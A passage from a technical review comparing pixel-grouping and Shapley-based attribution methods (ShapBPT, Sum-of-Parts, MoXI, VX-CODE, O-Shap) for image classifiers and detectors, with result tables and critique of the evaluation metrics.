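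So the experiment is good evidence that these neuron maps beat these pixel maps. It doesn't show that grouping correlated pixels is the reason.

### Regions of similar colour against rectangles

Rashid and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of grouping. Their ShapBPT method and SHAP's Partition Explainer both estimate Owen values, but ShapBPT groups pixels using a colour-based tree, while Partition Explainer uses a tree of rectangles. When both use the same number of classifier runs, differences in their results therefore come mostly from the trees.

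Besides the test on the artificial classifier described earlier, the paper reports six automated experiments. It plots most of the results and gives few numbers, so the table shows only the direction of the results.

| Experiment | Model and task | Images | Colour-based tree compared with rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | ResNet-50, photographs | 574 | Slightly worse on insertion, better on deletion, strong on overlap |
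| E3 | Swin transformer, photographs | 621 | Better on all four scores |
| E4 | YOLO11s, object detection | 274 | Better on most scores |
| E5 | Convolutional network, brown hair and eyeglasses | 106, 400 or 436 (the paper gives all three) | Strongest on overlap |
| E6 | Detection of defects in hazelnuts | 280 | Better, especially on max-IoU |
| E7 | ViT-Base 16 transformer, photographs | 593 | Better overall |

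A method whose pixel groups follow the image's content did well with convolutional networks, transformers and a detector. The evidence also extends beyond classifiers, since v in E6 measured the error on a map of suspected defects.

In each experiment, Rashid and colleagues tested whether all the methods (9 to 14) had the same average score, and rejected this hypothesis. A single method that scores worse than the rest can produce this result, so the tests don't establish that one tree beats the other.

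E3 also shows that a cleaner map is hard to interpret. With the Swin transformer, every method except ShapBPT gave considerable credit to the background. Rashid and colleagues describe this as confusion, and they may be right, but transformers may also use the background. Comparing a map with the outlines can't show whether it is right to highlight the background.

#### What twenty people preferred

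In E8, twenty graduate students ranked maps for four photographs from E1: a butterfly, a ladybug, a street sign and a bench. The students had a technical background in machine learning but no detailed knowledge of attribution methods. For each photograph, they ordered four unlabelled maps by how much each map helped them understand the prediction, which gave 80 rankings.

| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
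|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Rectangular regions | 6% | 3.24 |

The students clearly preferred ShapBPT to rectangles (p = 0.00008). Its lead over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) was only marginally significant. In discussions afterwards, the students said they liked the ShapBPT maps because they had little noise or blur.

The students' preference is useful to know for anyone designing a heatmap. It is little evidence of the maps' accuracy, because the students had no way to check them against the classifier. Four photographs are also too few to show how general the preference is. Rashid and colleagues call the study small and preliminary.

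### Changing only the segmentation

The merging algebra shows that dividing the background differently can greatly change an object's score. Measuring this effect in practice requires changing only the segments while keeping the image, classifier and attribution method fixed. A few studies do something close to this, but they report changes in the quality of the attribution maps, not in the object's total score.

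Rashid and colleagues varied the rule that builds their colour-based tree, using 100 photographs, one ResNet-50 and a budget of 100 runs per image. Leaving the perimeter out of the rule lowered AU-IoU by 2.7% and max-IoU by 3.8%, while leaving out colour lowered them by 12.6% and 24.4%. The segmentation matters for finding outlines because an object's outline usually coincides with a change in colour.

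The most informative comparison, which does not use outlines, comes from Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*. They averaged gradient-based scores within groups of pixels on 200 ImageNet photographs, and compared superpixels, squares and random groups, with the same number of groups each time. The table gives the deletion and insertion areas in percent.

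| Method | Test | Single pixels | Superpixels | Squares | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | Deletion (lower is better) | 14.0 | 13.8 | 21.4 | 23.0 |
| Simple gradient | Insertion (higher is better) | 54.2 | 62.9 | 58.0 | 42.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | Deletion | 11.3 | 13.4 | 18.5 | 21.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | Insertion | 60.5 | 64.4 | 61.8 | 49.3 |
| SmoothGrad | Deletion | 11.1 | 11.1 | 20.9 | 20.4 |
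| SmoothGrad | Insertion | 60.3 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 44.8 |

Replacing squares with the same number of superpixels improved the deletion area by 5 to 10 percentage points and the insertion area by about 3 to 5. This is good evidence that groups should follow the contents of the image rather than a grid.

The results are less clear on whether to group pixels at all. Superpixels beat single pixels on insertion for all three methods in the table, but on deletion they were slightly better for one method, equal for another and worse for the third. Squares, which are drawn without regard to the image's content, also beat single pixels on insertion but were much worse on deletion. Solid blocks apparently have some advantage in insertion tests, whatever their shape.

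Gong and colleagues calculate how the output responds when all the pixels in a group change slightly together. By the chain rule, this response is exactly the average of the pixels' own gradients, so interactions between the pixels don't affect it. These groups therefore aren't merged players in the Shapley sense, since interactions can make a merged player's Shapley value differ from the sum of its pixels' values.

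Gong and colleagues also compared several superpixel programs by eye and found that the choice made little difference. Superpixel size mattered more. Using 1,000 to 2,000 superpixels per image worked well, while very large superpixels made the maps less stable and less faithful.

#### Why grouped maps are more stable

One study focused mainly on stability, comparing maps of the same image from two networks. It used separate ResNet-18 networks trained on different parts of CIFAR-10 and, for ImageNet, two versions of EfficientNet-B0 from different software packages. The two maps were often quite different, and grouping the pixels into superpixels made them considerably more alike.

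Some of this follows from the arithmetic of averaging. Gong and colleagues prove that averaging within any fixed groups can't increase the Euclidean distance between two maps. Suppose one network's scores for two pixels are 1 and 0, and another's are 0 and 1. Averaging the two pixels gives 1/2 and 1/2 for both networks, so the distance falls from 1.41 to 0.

The averaged maps agree because they no longer show that the networks rely on different pixels. This may suit someone studying what distinguishes the classes in the data, since which of two equivalent pixels a network uses is an accident of training, but it removes information needed to debug one of the networks. Gong and colleagues draw the same distinction and intend their method for studying the data.

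#### Three segmentations side by side

Zhou and colleagues compare heatmaps from rectangular regions, SLIC superpixels and O-Shap's edge-based segments for six photographs, three with simple backgrounds and three with more complicated ones. The edge-based heatmaps look the most focused on the objects. The comparison includes no scores, so it doesn't show how much the attributions changed or whether the classifier ignored what the other heatmaps highlighted.

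### Groups that a network learns to choose

The Sum-of-Parts model of You et al. uses a network to learn the groups. It builds on a trained classifier, here a vision transformer, which stays unchanged. One added module selects up to 20 groups of patches, each covering 20% of the image. The classifier processes each group separately, and a second added module assigns the groups weights. The final output is the weighted sum of the group outputs.

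For comparison, they turned ordinary attribution methods into similar models by keeping the 20% of patches with the highest scores as a single group and hiding the rest. The table gives some of their results on ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects.

| Model | Error rate | IoU | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-Parts | 0.267 | 0.630 | 0.930 | 0.109 |
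| Top patches from SHAP | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.878 | 0.421 |
| Top patches from LIME | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.859 | 0.476 |
| Top patches from FullGrad | 0.448 | 0.511 | 0.805 | 0.430 |
| XDNN | 0.871 | 0.332 | 0.251 | 0.210 |

XDNN is a network designed to be easy to attribute. Sum-of-Parts had the best result of the 15 methods in every column. You et al. take the low error as support for their theory that groups let a self-attributing network model interactions.

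However, the comparison gives Sum-of-Parts a large advantage, because its 20 groups can together cover the whole image, while the SHAP version never uses more than a fifth of it. The number of groups seems to matter. You et al. report that performance levels off at five groups, and that using two instead of five raises the error rate by 6 percentage points. If five groups do about as well as the full model, two would have an error rate of roughly 0.33, slightly worse than the single group from SHAP.

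Sum-of-Parts is also a new model rather than an explanation of the original transformer. It makes almost three times as many mistakes as the transformer, which had an error rate of 0.097. Its group scores correctly describe how it reaches its own output, but they don't show how the transformer classifies a complete photograph.

As a debugging exercise, You and colleagues measured how much of the selected groups lay on objects. The share was 64.9% when the model was right and 57.3% when it was wrong. They conjecture that relying on the object helps the model avoid misleading backgrounds, though small or partly hidden objects could produce the same difference.

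### Keeping patches separate and adding interactions

MoXI, the method in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, CVPR 2024), takes account of pixels that work together without grouping them into objects. It keeps every patch separate and builds up a useful set one patch at a time.

Let S be the set of patches already chosen and b a candidate for the next place. If we treat S as a single player, the output with both visible breaks down as follows:

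v(S ∪ {b}) − v(∅) = [v(S) − v(∅)] + [v({b}) − v(∅)] + I(S, b)

The first bracket is the same for every candidate, so the patch that produces the highest output is the one whose individual effect plus interaction with S is highest. A patch that repeats what S already shows has a negative interaction, which lowers its rank.

Sumiyasu and colleagues illustrate this with images of four handwritten digits, where the label is the sum of the distinct digits. For the digits 9, 9, 5 and 3, the label is 17, because 9 is counted only once. The credit for 9 is split between the two 9s, so the Shapley values are 4.5, 4.5, 5 and 3. Revealing the digits from highest to lowest Shapley value shows 5 and both 9s before the 3, so the sum is only 14 after three digits. MoXI picks 9, 5 and 3, which add up to 17.

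The main experiment tested a small vision transformer on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, one from each class. The model divided each photograph into 196 patches. With only 4% of the image visible, about eight patches, the classifier was right 90% of the time when MoXI chose the patches, 25% when they were the ones with the highest Shapley values, and 2% when Grad-CAM chose them. A deletion version of MoXI removes, at each step, the patch whose removal does the most damage. Hiding 10% of the image this way lowered accuracy to 16%, compared with about 79% for Grad-CAM.

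MoXI's search is almost the same procedure as the insertion test used to score it. At each step, MoXI tries every remaining patch and keeps the one that gives the best output, and the test then reveals the patches in that order. Shapley values average over coalitions of every size, so there is no reason to expect them to be the best guide to the first eight patches. Sumiyasu and colleagues also estimated the Shapley values from 200 random samples, and sampling noise may have affected which patches came first.

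Sumiyasu and colleagues ran a better test of the selected patches by damaging them in a way the search had not used. They added fog or random noise to the patches instead of masking them, and accuracy again fell most when the damaged patches were the ones MoXI had chosen.

The maps are informative if read according to what each version measures. For a photograph of a duck, the insertion version selected patches of sea as well as duck, while the deletion version selected only the duck. The sea helps the classifier when very little of the image is visible, but removing the duck is the quickest way to change its prediction for the complete image.

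#### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object and assigns it a class. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024; CVPR 2026) adapts MoXI to detectors with a method called VX-CODE. Its value function v compares each detection on a masked image with the original detection, multiplies the overlap of their boxes by the similarity of their class probabilities, and takes the highest product.

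VX-CODE can also add several patches at once. Choosing one at a time fails when no single patch has an effect. In the 60-of-100 game, for example, adding any pixel changes nothing until 59 object pixels are visible, so until then object and background pixels score the same. Trying every pair or triple helps if two or three patches together have an effect, but it wouldn't help in that game.

The next table compares VX-CODE with SSGrad-CAM++, the best of the earlier methods, on 1,000 detections for each combination. Each cell gives the insertion area and then the deletion area.

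| Detector and dataset | SSGrad-CAM++ | VX-CODE, one patch at a time | VX-CODE, three at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, MS-COCO | 0.871 / 0.114 | 0.904 / 0.053 | 0.909 / 0.052 |
| Faster R-CNN, MS-COCO | 0.900 / 0.126 | 0.912 / 0.072 | 0.922 / 0.067 |
| DETR, PASCAL VOC | 0.813 / 0.166 | 0.841 / 0.073 | 0.838 / 0.067 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 0.890 / 0.140 | 0.827 / 0.067 | 0.850 / 0.063 |

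VX-CODE scored best in every comparison except insertion for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC. These results need careful interpretation because VX-CODE searches for the patch order with the best possible insertion score. Yamauchi and colleagues define the ideal order as the one that maximises the sum of the outputs after the first patch, the first two, the first three and so on. Dividing that sum by the number of patches gives the insertion area. The search proceeds step by step and, as the exception in the table shows, doesn't always find the best score.

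The ideal order describes the best case rather than the average that Shapley values describe, so a higher insertion area doesn't mean that the ideal order divides credit more fairly.

A detector trained on images with a planted marker provides more independent evidence. The marker, a small square, appeared just outside the upper right corner of the object's bounding box in 70% of the images, whatever the object was. In an example with an aeroplane, VX-CODE highlighted both the aeroplane and the marker. Two other methods highlighted only the marker, and SSGrad-CAM++ highlighted almost the whole box.

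The method is slow when it considers combinations of patches. Searching over pairs took 768 seconds per detection. This fell to 96 seconds, with almost no change in the scores, when the search considered only the 30 most promising patches and used pairs only for the first 10% of the selection.

### Where the yardsticks agree and clash

Sometimes all the measures favour the same method, as with ShapBPT on the Swin transformer and Sum-of-Parts on ImageNet-S. A clean, object-shaped map does well on both outline overlap and people's preferences, so agreement between those two is less significant than it seems. In E1, ShapBPT and Grad-CAM had the best overlap scores and were also the students' first and second choices.

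Insertion gave a different order in that experiment, with the rectangular regions slightly ahead of ShapBPT, yet the students put the rectangular regions last in 38 of 80 rankings. If the insertion result is right, the students preferred maps that were slightly worse at picking out what the classifier needs.

You et al. found a similar conflict. Patches chosen by FullGrad overlapped the objects more than patches chosen by SHAP, with an IoU of 0.511 against 0.391, but they were less useful to the classifier. Its error rate was 44.8% with the FullGrad patches and 30.6% with the SHAP patches, and FullGrad also had a smaller insertion area. Deletion area can be misleading too, since XDNN had the second-best deletion area of all the models but misclassified 87% of the images.

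Even two measures of location can give conflicting results. Zhou and colleagues tested O-Shap with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-S50, a 50-class version of the same dataset. Higher is better for every score in the table.

| Measure | SHAP | h-Shap | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the outline (mean IoU) | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Match with the bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |

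Whether O-Shap beat SHAP depended on the measure. O-Shap scored best against object outlines but clearly worse than SHAP against bounding boxes. This may be because a box includes background in its corners, which a map that follows the outline leaves out. On the pointing game, which measures how much of a map's total score falls on the target, the two were practically tied.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the segmentation, because it omits the versions with rectangles and SLIC superpixels. The method labelled SHAP took 3.65 seconds per image and O-Shap took 2.52, so neither can have calculated exact scores for 50,176 pixels. Some of the difference between them may come from how each approximates its scores.
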